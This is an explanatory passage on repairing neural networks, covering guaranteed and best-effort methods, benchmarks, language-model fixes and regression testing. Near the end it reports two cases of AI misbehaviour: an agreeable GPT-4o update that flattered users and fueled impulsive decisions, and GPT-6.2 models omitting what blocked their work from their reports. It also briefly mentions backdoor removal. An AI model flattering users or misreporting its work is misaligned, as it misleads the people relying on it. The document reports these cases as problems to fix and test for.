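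Tao and colleagues repaired both classifiers in about an hour each without changing their architecture. Their method adds inequalities that fix which units are on or off at each listed input, so the outputs become linear in the changed weights without a second channel. In the small network, the third unit has to stay off at input 0.5, which requires 0.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≤ 0.5. The smallest changes to the same weights are then Δ₂ = 0.6, Δ₃ = 1.2 and Δ₄ = −0.1. Their sizes add up to 1.9, slightly more than the 1.73 of the decoupled repair, but they work in the ordinary network. The extra inequalities may exclude a valid repair, so failing to find one no longer proves that none exists. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) extends guaranteed editing to requirements on how fast a network's output changes.

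The most serious limit of a point guarantee is that it doesn't cover unlisted inputs, even those close to listed ones. For example, after the decoupled repair, the small network outputs −1.6*x* between 0 and 1 and about 0.53*x* − 1 between 1 and 2, so its output jumps from −1.6 to about −0.47 at input 1. The original network returned −1 there and had no jumps anywhere. In a controller, a jump like that could turn a tiny change in a sensor reading into an abrupt change of command, even though both listed inputs would still pass every check.

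A developer can reduce this risk by also listing inputs that the network already handles correctly. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for text classifiers. One of its repair lists contained 108 sentences altered to fool a classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative. A second list contained 800 reviews whose classification had to stay the same. The method approximates the effect of changing one layer, solves for a small change, and repeats until a check shows that the network classifies every altered sentence correctly. That final check provides the guarantee for those sentences. The researchers also checked the protected reviews afterward.

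The repaired classifier got everything on both lists right, and its accuracy on new altered sentences rose from 22.3% to 69.0%. A network fine-tuned in full also got all 108 sentences right, but reached only 50.2% on new altered ones. However, the guaranteed repair lowered accuracy on other ordinary reviews from 98.2% to 91.4%, a larger loss than fine-tuning caused. Hsu and colleagues found that general accuracy fell to nearly zero without the protected list. A longer protected list preserved more general accuracy, but the classifier improved less on new altered sentences.

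## Guaranteed repair for whole regions of inputs

A region contains infinitely many inputs, so an engineer cannot give the solver an inequality for each one. In the small network, checking the ends of each straight piece was enough. In any number of dimensions, it is likewise enough to check the corners of each linear region. The output at any input in the region is a weighted average of the outputs at its corners, so linear inequalities that hold at every corner hold throughout the region.

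### Turning a region into a list of key points

Sotoudeh and Thakur use this fact to turn region repair into point repair. They cut the specified region along the borders of the network's linear regions and list the corners of all the pieces, which they call key points. For the small network's region specification, the key points are 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

The list is only useful if the repair leaves the borders where they are. The decoupled network does, because its activation channel never changes. However, its output can jump at a border, so input 1 needs separate inequalities for the piece on its left and the piece on its right. With the same Δ₂, Δ₃ and Δ₄ as in the point repair, these four outputs must lie between −0.8 and −0.4:

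- at 0.5: −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂
- at 1, on the left piece: −1 − Δ₂
- at 1, on the right piece: −1 − Δ₂ + Δ₃ + Δ₄
- at 1.5: −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄

The first output requires Δ₂ to be at least −0.2, and the second requires it to be at most −0.2, so Δ₂ must be exactly −0.2. The other two changes can stay at zero. This gives the weight of 0.8 that passed the check earlier. The engineer would have to loosen the specification to leave any margin for rounding.

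The number of key points depends heavily on the dimension of the region. In the worst case, it grows exponentially with the size of the network. A more typical estimate is on the order of *mⁿ* pieces for an *n*-dimensional region in a network with *m* units. For 300 units, that is about 300 pieces on a line, 90,000 on a plane and over two trillion in five dimensions. Sotoudeh and Thakur could find the pieces efficiently only for lines and planes, so they repaired only those. Networks with smoothly curved activation functions have no linear regions, so this method can repair them only at points.

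### Fog at every density

In the first region experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired the digit reader, which has 88,010 parameters, along lines from clear digits to their foggy versions. A hundred lines produced 16,024 key points. They repaired the second and third layers separately. They skipped the first layer because it has a weight for every pixel in every unit, which would have given the solver too many unknowns.

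For comparison, they fine-tuned the whole network on random samples from the same lines, using as many samples as there were key points. They tried two learning rates, which set the size of each training step. Before repair, the network correctly classified 19.5% of a separate set of 10,000 foggy digits.

| Repair | Drawdown, 10 lines | Accuracy on new foggy digits, 10 lines | Drawdown, 100 lines | Accuracy on new foggy digits, 100 lines |
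|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed, layer 2 | 1.3 | 50.2% | 2.4 | 62.4% |
| Guaranteed, layer 3 | 5.7 | 51.6% | 5.9 | 65.5% |
| Fine-tuning, higher rate | 56.0 | 23.7% | 31.4 | 57.2% |
| Fine-tuning, lower rate | 8.3 | 47.0% | 3.2 | 79.5% |

With 100 lines, fine-tuning at the lower rate beat the layer 3 repair on both measures. It reached 79.5% on new foggy digits, compared with 65.5% for the layer 3 repair, and took less than two seconds. The layer 2 repair had slightly lower drawdown than fine-tuning, but took 11 minutes and generalized worse. The guaranteed method did better with 10 lines, where fine-tuning seems to have overfitted the few examples.

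Sotoudeh and Thakur stress how much fine-tuning depends on its settings, and the higher rate did fail badly. With 50 lines, fine-tuning got stuck and left a network that read about 11% of digits correctly, roughly what guessing would achieve. But a developer can try both rates in a few seconds and keep the better network, so this is a weak objection to fine-tuning a model this small.

The guaranteed repair has a proof that covers every density of fog on the listed lines. A developer might be able to get the same proof for the fine-tuned network by finding that network's own key points and running the network on each one. This would be easy, since finding the linear regions along all 100 lines took one second. If the network passed at every point, it would have the same guarantee and better generalization. The experiment did not include this check.

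### Ten slices of a collision-avoidance rule

The second experiment used one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. It has 13,350 parameters and takes five inputs that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft. The network was known to break a safety rule that covers a five-dimensional region. The region has too many dimensions for finding key points, so Sotoudeh and Thakur picked ten random two-dimensional slices that contained violations. Together, these slices had over 150,000 key points. The repair took 21 seconds and changed only the last layer. The solver proved that no repair existed for any other layer.

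The repaired network obeys the rule everywhere on the ten slices. A further test used 5,466 violations from other slices and the same number of inputs that the original network handled correctly. The repair fixed all but 290 of the violations and broke none of the correct cases. Full fine-tuning left 216 violations but broke 650 correct cases. It also increased the errors on inputs sampled from the ten slices from three to 181.

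A more limited form of fine-tuning, which changed one layer and stopped early, compares better with guaranteed repair. Applied to either of the last two layers, it fixed all 5,466 violations and broke less than 1% of the correct cases. But it left 10 to 50 errors on the sampled inputs from the ten slices, so it would have failed the specification. It is hard to tell from these figures which method produced the safer network.

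The guarantee has little practical value here. The ten slices are two-dimensional, so they have no volume in the five-dimensional input space, and a real encounter between two aircraft will almost never fall on one of them. As with a best-effort repair, the case for this one depends on the test results.

### Patching one linear region at a time

REASSURE makes local fixes by adding two small networks for each linear region that contains a failure, leaving the original network unchanged. The patch network computes a linear correction to the output, and the support network fades the correction out beyond the region's edge so that the output has no jumps.

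This protects the rest of the network's behavior very well, but it hardly generalizes. In Tao and colleagues' tests on foggy digits, REASSURE had no drawdown and no generalization, like a lookup table, but it used far more memory and computation than a table would. Each patched region added 164,851 parameters to a digit reader that had started with 89,610. After 500 patches, a deeper digit reader grew from about 150,000 parameters to 318 million and took a minute to read one image.

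REASSURE can in principle repair a whole polytope by patching every faulty linear region inside it. However, there are usually far too many of these regions, and the software has no way to find them all.

Tao and colleagues also describe cases in which REASSURE returns a network that violates the specification, despite the theorems behind it. If two listed inputs in the same linear region have conflicting requirements, the software does not detect the conflict and returns an incorrect network. Checking the finished network would reveal the error.

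### Moving the borders out of the way

Tao and colleagues' own method, APRNN, keeps the architecture and moves the borders. They explain it with another small network, whose output must stay between 0 and 0.4 for inputs from 1.5 to 3. If an engineer repairs only the two ends of this interval, the outputs there become acceptable, but the graph peaks at the border at input 2, where the output is 0.532.

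APRNN first adjusts the weights so that this border moves from 2 to 3. The interval then lies in one linear region, so its graph is a straight line and repairing the two ends is enough. In the final network, the output rises from 0.1 at input 1.5 to 0.4 at input 3. For larger networks, APRNN fixes each unit as on or off with the same kind of inequalities as in its point repair, and requires the same on/off pattern at every corner of the region.

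The engineer now has to count only the corners of the specified region, not the linear regions. Some regions have few corners even in a space with many dimensions. Tao and colleagues took five foggy images of the digit 8 that a network had misread and rotated each one to seven angles between −30° and 30°. Each region consisted of all blends of the seven rotated copies, so it had seven corners in a space of 784 dimensions. The repair took 59 seconds.

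The proof does not cover a digit turned to an angle between those of two rotated images, because a blend of the two looks like a double exposure. In tests, however, accuracy on the five digits at all whole-degree angles rose from 35.8% to 99.3%, and accuracy on other rotated foggy 8s rose from 36.5% to 97.5%. Accuracy on clean digits did not fall. All the foggy test images were 8s, so the tests did not measure whether the repaired network now reads other foggy digits as 8s.

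APRNN can also repair the five-dimensional regions that were infeasible to repair in 2021. Tao and colleagues repaired the same ACAS Xu network on 24 small five-dimensional boxes in 56 seconds. The repair also fixed all 169,625 other violations in their test set, but it introduced violations on 0.6% of the about 284 million inputs where the network had obeyed the rules.

They then repaired the network over its entire input space for all five safety rules that apply to it, dividing the space into 27,600 pieces. The repair took 102 seconds. This result is much stronger than a proof about ten slices. However, the proof covers only five rules about single commands, and the flights that Bak and Tran found show how commands can add up to a collision, so Tao and colleagues go too far when they call the repaired network provably safe. They also did not report how much this repair changed the network's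 other advice.

Boxes are hard to repair in higher dimensions because a box with *d* dimensions has 2*ᵈ* corners. If 16 pixels in an image of a digit may vary independently, the region has 65,536 corners, and APRNN took 3.7 hours to repair it. Ma and colleagues report that the linear program for such a region has over a billion coefficients and needs 200 gigabytes of memory. If all 784 pixels may vary, the region has about 10²³⁶ corners.

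Tao and colleagues found that these 16-dimensional repairs caused a drawdown of less than 0.5 points in every case, but Ma and colleagues, who tested APRNN as a competitor to their own method, found losses of up to 20 points. Both teams used the same digit reader but different images.

### Repairing and verifying in turns

The counterexample-guided loop, which alternates between repair and verification, avoids corners but may never end. Suppose the engineer of the small network may change only the weight from the input to the second hidden unit, and always makes the smallest change that fixes the listed inputs. The verifier first returns input 0.9, where the output is −0.9. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.889 raises this output to the limit of −0.8, but inputs just above 0.9 still violate it. If the verifier next returns 0.95, the weight falls to 0.842, and if it then returns 0.975, the weight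 falls to 0.821. As long as each new counterexample lies halfway between the last one and 1, the weight approaches 0.8 without reaching it.

A verifier that always returned the worst violation would end this loop within two rounds. Boetius and colleagues left open whether even such a verifier always ends the loop for ReLU networks on bounded inputs. Making each repair slightly larger than necessary often helps if the specification leaves room for it, but this one does not. In practice, developers limit the number of rounds, so some repairs fail.

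### Bounds in place of fixed patterns

ProRepair is a loop of this kind. Its verifier computes bounds on the network's output over a whole region without following every pattern of on and off units. For example, when the input to the repaired small network is between 0.5 and 1.5, its third unit outputs at least 0 and its second at most 1.2, so the network's output is at least −1.2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit of −0.8.

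Splitting the interval at 1 makes the bounds exact. On the left half the third unit is off, so the output is −0.8*x*. On the right half it is on, and the output is 0.2*x* − 1. The lowest value on both halves is −0.8, which meets the specification. ProRepair's bounds are tighter than the crude bound used here, but splitting improves them for the same reason.

In outline, Ma and colleagues' procedure is:

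1. Compute bounds on the outputs over the region. If they prove the specification, stop.
2. Otherwise, use the bounds to estimate which input violates the specification most, and run the network on it.
3. If the input really fails, repair the network at that point.
4. Split the region in two along the input that contributes most to the looseness of the bounds, and start again with the smaller regions.
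5. Report failure if the number of regions exceeds 10,000.

The point repair in step 3 changes the early layers and keeps the last few fixed. ProRepair starts from the values that the early layers output for the failing input and searches nearby for a small box of values for which the bounds prove that the last layers give an acceptable output. It then trains the early layers until their output for the failing input falls inside this box. Unlike the linear programs in the older methods, this training does not find the smallest possible change.

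Ma and colleagues tested ProRepair on the 36 ACAS Xu networks that violate the rule about advising "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and slow. ProRepair repaired all 36, in 4.4 seconds on average, while APRNN repaired only eight. In hard cases, ProRepair also used a verifier that always gives a definite answer.

This comparison probably makes APRNN look worse than it is. One of its 28 failures was on the network that Tao and colleagues had repaired for five rules at once. They had divided the input space into 27,600 pieces, while Ma and colleagues gave APRNN only a little over 500. A finer division makes it easier to fit each piece into one linear region. But someone has to choose APRNN's division by hand, whereas ProRepair finds its own, with 22 to 445 regions per network.

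Nobody knows what else changed in the 36 repaired networks. Ma and colleagues did not measure drawdown because the training and test data for ACAS Xu are not public. They could have tested the repaired networks on a sample of inputs that the old networks handled correctly, as Sotoudeh and Thakur did. Without such a test, a regulator would have no reason to accept a repaired network, even if the proof is correct.

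ProRepair also handles many more dimensions. On small color images, Ma and colleagues let a set number of pixels vary by up to two brightness levels out of 255. APRNN handled at most nine dimensions on these images. ProRepair succeeded in all 50 attempts with 20 dimensions and in 41 of 50 with 160. The verifier limits how many dimensions ProRepair can handle. When the researchers replaced it with the crudest of three alternatives, none of the 50 repairs in 160 dimensions succeeded.

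In another test, all 784 pixels of a digit could vary, and ProRepair succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts. But each pixel could change by only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary image files store brightness in steps of about 0.004, so for a camera that produces such files, each region contained only one possible image and the result is a point guarantee.

### Guaranteed repair of transformers

Guaranteed repairs have reached networks with more than a hundred million parameters, but only for lists of inputs. For example, Tao and colleagues repaired an image classifier with 144 million parameters for 50 photographs by changing a single layer near its end. Size doesn't fundamentally limit a guarantee for a list of inputs, because a developer can fine-tune a model of any size and run it on the whole list. Guarantees for regions are harder to achieve, and transformers do badly there.

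One reason is that a transformer's attention layers multiply together values that all depend on the input. This means the output is not piecewise-linear, so checking the corners of a region proves nothing about the points between them. Most transformers also use GELU, a smoothly curved activation function. Tao and colleagues tried APRNN on a small digit-recognition network with GELUs, and repairing 100 foggy digits lowered its accuracy on clean digits by 42 percentage points.

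ProRepair does not require a network to be piecewise linear. Ma and colleagues used it for point repair on a traffic-sign classifier with GELUs, and the classifier lost only 1.4 points of accuracy. But region repair with ProRepair needs a verifier that can handle the network, and this year's verification competition included only tiny transformers.

WARP, the method for text classifiers, comes closest to a region guarantee for a full-size transformer. Hsu and colleagues applied it to BERT and DistilBERT, two older language models with about 110 million and 66 million parameters. They changed only the second-to-last layer, a 768-by-768 table of weights, and restricted the change so that the solver had to choose only 3,072 numbers. Earlier guaranteed methods for transformers had typically changed only the final layer, which has two rows of weights in a two-class classifier.

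The repair lists contained between 47 and 108 altered texts, and the repaired models classified all of them correctly. On one of the two tasks, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy on ordinary examples fell from about 99% to 84% for DistilBERT and 86% for BERT. Accuracy on new altered examples rose by less than nine points, to 44% and 48%, which is still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

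WARP also provides a guarantee for a region around each listed text, but the region consists of lists of 768 numbers, which the earlier layers produce from texts and pass to the repaired layer. Hsu and colleagues calculate how fast the last two layers' scores can change and use this to find a distance within which the predicted class cannot change. The calculation is very cautious, and in random tests the class first changed at 25 to 400 times the guaranteed distance.

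Replacing one word in a sentence changes many of these 768 numbers, and the proof does not show that any other sentence is within the guaranteed distance. The region may therefore contain no real text except the listed sentence.

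## Repair without a guarantee

Most deployed models are too large for anyone to prove that a repair holds over a whole region of inputs, or they fail in ways nobody can specify. Their developers use best-effort repair and judge it by failure rate and accuracy. For example, *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts a repair as successful if the failure rate drops below a chosen threshold and accuracy falls by no more than a chosen amount. A model can meet both conditions and still fail on the input a customer reported.

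Researchers developed most of these methods on image classifiers. Some retrain the whole model on better data, some adjust only the weights that seem responsible for the failure, and some change one layer or the network's structure.

### Retraining on chosen data

Retraining requires new images that someone has to label. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) describes HUDD, a method that reduces this work by selecting new images that resemble the known failures. The researchers developed it with a maker of in-car sensors. One of the company's networks classifies pictures of the driver's eye into eight gaze directions.

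HUDD compares images by their heatmaps. A heatmap records how much each unit in a layer contributed to the network's answer. HUDD computes it by dividing the output score among the units of the previous layer in proportion to their contributions, then repeating this layer by layer. Two images that the network gets wrong for the same reason should have similar heatmaps even if they look different.

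The procedure is:

1. Compute a heatmap for every test image that the network got wrong, and group the images with similar heatmaps.
2. Have an engineer look at a few images from each group to find the common cause.
3. Collect a large set of new, unlabeled images.
4. Select the new images whose heatmaps are closest to a group, taking more for the larger groups.
5. Label the selected images.
6. Duplicate images from the smaller groups until all groups are the same size, so that rare causes get as much weight as common ones.
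7. Continue training the network on the original data plus the new images.

For the gaze network, HUDD selected 1,615 of 72,500 new images for labeling. In some groups of failures the pupil was barely visible, and in others the gaze was close to the border between two directions. In one group the eye was looking straight ahead, and the network has no class for that. Retraining cannot fix this failure because all eight existing classes are wrong for these images, so an engineer has to add a ninth class.

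HUDD can also miss a failure because it assumes that the network fails on the new images as often as on the test images, and for the same reasons. If a network fails in snow and the developer collects the new images in summer, HUDD still fills the quota for the snow group with the images closest to it.

When Fahmy and colleagues tested HUDD on six networks, accuracy rose by 0.28 to 30.24 percentage points. But choosing the same number of new images at random worked almost as well. In the network with the largest gain, random selection raised accuracy by 28.84 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from having more data, although random selection slightly lowered accuracy in the gaze network. The reported gains are also probably slightly too high, because the researchers measured accuracy on the same test set whose failures they had grouped.

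Computing heatmaps requires access to the network's internals, which companies often lack for models they buy. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (2022), a later paper by the same team, avoids this requirement by grouping failing images by features extracted from the images.

DeepRepair is an alternative for developers who have only a few failing images. It learns the visual style of those images, applies it to ordinary training images and fine-tunes the network on the results. For the foggy digits, it would add similar fog to clear digits whose labels are already known. This would not help with a failure unrelated to style, such as a digit in an unusual position.

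### Adjusting the weights that seem responsible

Retraining can change every weight in the network. Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Arachne*, object that it may leave the failure in place or remove it at the expense of answers that were correct. Their method changes only a few weights:

1. Consider only the weights that lead into the final layer.
2. For each one, measure how strongly the error on the failing inputs responds to a change in the weight, and discard all but the most sensitive weights.
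3. For the rest, also measure how much each weight contributes to the output. Keep a weight unless another one scores higher on both measures.
4. Add a sample of inputs that the network handles correctly.
5. Search for new values for the chosen weights that fix the failing inputs and preserve the correct ones.

If three weights score (5, 1), (3, 3) and (2, 2) on the two measures, Arachne keeps the first two and drops the third, because the second scores higher on both.

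The search uses a swarm of candidate solutions, each of which is a list of values for the chosen weights. In every round, each candidate moves partly toward the best list it has found so far and partly toward the best list that any candidate has found. Arachne scores a list as

(*F* + 1)/(*L*₁ + 1) + (*K* + 1)/(*L*₂ + 1),

where *F* is the number of failing inputs it fixes and *K* is the number of correct inputs it keeps correct. *L*₁ and *L*₂ measure the remaining error on the two sets, so a list also gets credit for bringing an input closer to the right answer.

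This score allows new errors. If *L*₁ and *L*₂ are equal and stay the same, fixing ten more failures exactly offsets breaking ten correct inputs. The score also leaves out all correct inputs outside the sample, although they pass through the same weights. Arachne cannot repair a failure that arises before the final layer. If the earlier layers turn a school bus and a truck into the same numbers, no choice of weights in the final layer can separate them.

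In one experiment, Arachne reduced the most common confusion of a classifier for small color images by 27.5% without new training data. Sohn and colleagues recommend it as a temporary patch until the developer can retrain the model.

I-REPAIR also looks for weights that affect the failures more than the correct answers, but then trains those weights in the usual way. SHARPEN, the method by Sun and colleagues, first ranks whole layers by their contribution to the failure and then looks for faulty units in the worst ones. It typically lowers accuracy by less than two points. It can be used to remove backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model give an attacker's chosen answer, by comparing the faulty model with a clean one. This limits its value, since a developer with a clean model could simply deploy that one.

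Ma and colleagues point out that such methods usually need a lot of data to find the right weights and cannot handle a specification that covers a whole region.

### Changing a layer or the structure

3M-DNN splits a network into consecutive parts and repairs each one separately. Suppose the small network from the earlier sections must output −0.8 at input 0.5, where it currently returns −0.5. Only the second hidden unit is on at this input. Its incoming weight is 1 and its outgoing weight is −1. To fix the output by changing only the incoming weight, an engineer has to raise it to 1.6.

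3M-DNN instead chooses a target for the value between the two parts, for example 0.632. The first part then needs a weight of about 1.265 to turn 0.5 into 0.632, and the second needs a weight of about −1.265 to turn 0.632 into −0.8. Neither weight changes by more than 0.27. Because the middle value is known, the two unknown weights never multiply each other, and a verifier can handle each part separately. However, the program has to search for a good middle value, which takes a lot of computation.

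The repaired network is correct at input 0.5, but its output at input 1 has changed from −1 to −1.6, and nothing in the method prevents this. REASSURE, which patches one linear region at a time, protects other inputs much better but works on few networks because it needs at least three consecutive layers in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer.

### Sixteen methods under the same conditions

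You et al. cite interviews in which practitioners gave two reasons for not using repair tools. They did not trust the published results, because researchers had tested the methods on different datasets and some had used test data for the repair. They also feared that fixing wrong answers would make models less robust and less fair, and would break answers that had been correct.

You and colleagues therefore compared 16 methods in one study, presented at a software engineering conference in April 2026. They found 36 but dropped one because of its age and 19 because they could not reproduce or adapt them. The five test models ranged from an 8-layer digit reader to a 249-layer classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The other three classified faces (UTKFace) and small images of objects (CIFAR10, and a variant called CIFAR10S in which some images have no color).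 The researchers used separate data to repair each model, choose its best version and test it, and ran every method three times on each dataset.

| Family | Methods | Ran on all five datasets | Average change in accuracy | Failures fixed | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 6 | 3 | +0.17% | 14.82% | 1.94% |
| Layer or structure | 2 | 0 | −0.50% | 5.99% | 0.94% |
| Selected weights | 8 | 5 | −1.01% | 7.32% | 1.72% |

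The changes in accuracy are relative to the original accuracy. The share of failures fixed is calculated on test inputs not used for the repair, so it measures generalization. This puts REASSURE at a disadvantage, because its proof covers only the inputs used for the repair.

The +0.17% average makes whole-model methods look safer than they are. In five of their 30 combinations of method and dataset, the repair lowered accuracy by more than 10%. The study labels these results "corrupted" and gives no figures for them, so the average apparently leaves them out. Counting each as a loss of only 10% would lower the average to about −1.5%, the worst average of the three families. A developer would notice such a large loss in the first test and discard the model, but would already have spent time on the repair.

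The results for layer methods come from only six combinations. REASSURE ran on only two datasets, the digits and CIFAR10. 3M-DNN ran out of memory on ImageNet, and You and colleagues limited it to repairing one part of each network to save time, which removed its main advantage. They did not test the guaranteed methods of Sotoudeh and Thakur or of Tao and colleagues, so the study provides little evidence about guaranteed repair in general.

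No method was among the best on every measure. Methods that changed the model more tended to fix more failures but also to break more correct answers. You and colleagues define the negative flip rate as a share of the inputs that the old model got right, but they report it as a share of all test inputs. On average, DeepRepair had a rate of 0.48% and I-REPAIR 4.05%. Apricot, which trains 20 versions of the model on different parts of the training data to decide how to adjust the weights, had 2.25%.

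These rates can look much worse as counts. The original CIFAR10 model got 689 of the 5,000 test images wrong. I-REPAIR fixed about 135 of these errors but broke about 368 correct answers. On ImageNet, Arachne fixed about 24 of 7,075 failures and broke about 28 correct answers. Editable Training, which retrains a model to make later corrections easier, barely changed accuracy on CIFAR10S, but it broke more than 1,200 correct answers on the 10,000 test images and fixed about as many wrong ones.

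Two methods avoided such damage, mainly because they did very little. GenMuNN never lowered average accuracy, but it fixed nothing on four of the five datasets. VeRe had a negative flip rate of just 0.06%, but it ran on only one of the datasets.

Other side effects varied by method. HUDD improved accuracy on most of the datasets, with a gain of 5% on CIFAR10S, but its repaired models were always easier to fool with tiny deliberate changes to the image. On the face dataset, 3M-DNN worsened a measure of unequal treatment across races by 44%, while a method called INNER improved it by 34%. A lender and a carmaker could reasonably choose different methods, depending on which side effects matter most to them.

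A developer can reduce these side effects by keeping the old model and combining its answers with those of the patched one, for example by averaging their confidence scores. You et al. tried several versions of this method on five repaired models and found that it reduced the damage to robustness, fairness and previously correct answers while keeping accuracy fairly high. The method requires running two models for every input.

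Repair worked less well on larger models. Apricot fixed more than 70% of the digit reader's failures but only 2.6% of those on CIFAR10S, and on ImageNet it ruined the model. Methods that fine-tune or retrain on selected or augmented data performed best on ImageNet. All the models were image classifiers, and even the largest was far smaller than a commercial language model, so these figures cannot be used to predict how well a chatbot repair will work.

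### Fixing a language model

Developers can try to repair a language model by fine-tuning it, editing a few of its weights, adding instructions, filtering its output or returning to the previous version. Fine-tuning affects every conversation, including those the developers didn't mean to change, and its side effects can be worse than the original problem.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the model overly agreeable. It endorsed users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert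 testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve the release measured agreeableness.

OpenAI changed the model's instructions within two days, which quickly reduced the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Restoring an old version is often the safest fix because that version has already been widely used and its weaknesses are better known. But doing so also gives up the update's improvements, and it cannot fix a failure that the old version shares.

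A developer can try to correct a single fact in a model by changing a few weights instead of retraining it. Researchers call this model editing. Papers on editing methods had reported success rates of about 96%, but *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports an average of 38.5% in a more realistic test.

Much of the gap comes from a shortcut called teacher forcing, which *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains in detail. A language model normally writes an answer piece by piece, basing each piece on what it has already written. With teacher forcing, the tester supplies the correct answer along with the question, and the model predicts each piece from the correct pieces before it.

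Suppose a company has moved its headquarters from San Francisco to Salt Lake City, and a developer edits the model to reflect this. If the edit fails, the model still outputs "San Francisco". In a test with teacher forcing, the model gets the first word wrong. The tester then supplies "Salt", and the model correctly predicts "Lake". Given "Salt Lake", it predicts "City". Scored word by word, the failed edit gets two out of three. The test also stops after the third word, so it misses any errors the model would have added after that.

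*The Mirage of Model Editing* found that every editing method did worse when models wrote their own answers, and that the weakest methods lost the most. The methods also failed badly after 1,000 successive edits to the same model. An edit may still be useful for one urgent correction if the developer checks it by asking the question as a user would.

Side effects of edits are also hard to measure. One test in the 2026 paper measured whether unrelated answers stay correct after an edit. An unedited Llama 3 model scored 35.7% on about half of the questions and zero on the other half, so a low score after an edit is not evidence that the edit did damage.

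Adding instructions is much easier, because the developer only has to write them and the weights stay the same. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, the two new models took fewer improper actions than their predecessor in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem on a page titled "Blocker Deception".

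OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions in Codex, its coding agent, by adding instructions, but did not eliminate them. A user who relies on the agent's report still has to check whether it finished the work. The instructions also don't help a company that uses the same model in its own software, unless the company adds similar ones.

An output filter checks each reply before the user sees it and blocks or changes it if necessary. For a very narrow specification, a filter can provide a guarantee. If a chatbot has revealed an employee's phone number, a simple program can delete that exact string from every reply, regardless of the model's size. But the model could still write the number in words or put spaces between the digits. A filter that uses another model to recognize such variants will catch more of them, but it provides no guarantee.

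### The case for best-effort repair

Speed is one reason to choose a best-effort repair. HUDD took about a minute to repair the digit reader and 12 hours to repair the ImageNet model, and OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions within two days of the faulty update. A failing system may keep harming people while engineers work out a specification, so a quick fix that removes half of the failures can do more good than a guaranteed fix a month later. Some best-effort methods are slow, though. I-REPAIR took 144 hours on ImageNet, and Apricot took 227 hours on the much smaller CIFAR10 model.

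Another reason is that developers can fine-tune or instruct models that are far too large for a region proof. They also don't have to define the failure exactly, since a hundred examples of misleading replies are enough to start fine-tuning a chatbot.

The strongest argument for best-effort repair is that it can improve behavior on inputs nobody has reported. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's experiment with 100 lines of foggy images, for example, the better of two fine-tuned networks classified more new foggy digits correctly than either network repaired with a guarantee.

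However, not every repair achieves this much. In the comparison by You and colleagues, even the whole-model methods left about 85% of the failures in the test data unfixed. A developer who can test only on the reported failures could easily mistake such a repair for a complete one.

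## Testing the patched system before release

A repair that works on every reported case may have broken something else, so the developer has to test the patched system on four kinds of material, in this order:

1. New cases of the same failure, to measure generalization.
2. Unrelated cases, to measure drawdown.
3. Cases that the old model got right, to find the negative flips.
4. The complete system, with its real sensors, software and safety devices.

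Testing in this order saves work, because a patch that doesn't help with new foggy digits needs no further testing. The developer has to set the new cases aside before starting the repair. If she tries ten patches and keeps the one with the best score, she needs another set of unused cases for the final test, because that patch's score is partly due to luck.

Regression testing means rerunning old tests after a change. In ordinary software, a team can add a test for every bug it fixes and block any release that fails one. A patch to a neural network usually breaks at least a few cases, so blocking every release that has new errors is rarely realistic. A developer can still block releases with new errors on a short list of critical cases, including every failure that earlier patches fixed.

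### What net accuracy hides

Suppose the old model gets 9,500 of 10,000 test cases right. A patch corrects 120 of the 500 errors and breaks 70 of the correct answers. Accuracy rises from 95% to 95.5%, but 0.7% of all cases are newly broken. If the test resembles real use and the product handles a million requests a day, the patched model will fail about 7,000 requests a day that the old model would have gotten right.

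*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides negative flips by the new model's errors, which makes the same 70 flips look worse. The patch introduced 70 of the new model's 450 errors, or 15.6%. This ratio helps compare models of different accuracy, because a model that makes few errors can't have many negative flips.

The developer has to run both versions on the same cases to find the flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested signals available while a language model answers, and found none that worked everywhere for predicting which correct answers an update would break. The study made the models' answers reproducible, but many chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same version can get a question right once and wrong the next time. When testing such a chatbot, the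 developer should ask each question several times.

A larger test also makes it easier to tell a real improvement from chance. If a patch were as likely to break a case as to fix one, the numbers of fixed and broken cases among 190 changed cases would typically differ by about 14, the square root of 190. A difference of 50 therefore almost certainly reflects a real improvement. In a test a tenth the size, with 12 cases fixed and 7 broken, the difference of 5 could easily be chance.

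Some damage doesn't show up in this comparison. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes inputs that the old model still classifies correctly after small deliberate changes, but the new model does not. Both models classify the original input correctly, so the developer has to attack both to see the difference.

### Weighting the flips by harm

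Accuracy weights every error equally, so a patch can improve accuracy and still make the product more dangerous. Suppose the model reads traffic signs, and all 120 corrected cases were confusions between two similar speed limits. Of the 70 new errors, 64 are of the same kind, and 6 are missed stop signs. If a confused speed limit counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed stop sign as 50, the patch removes 120 units of harm and adds 64 + 300 = 364.

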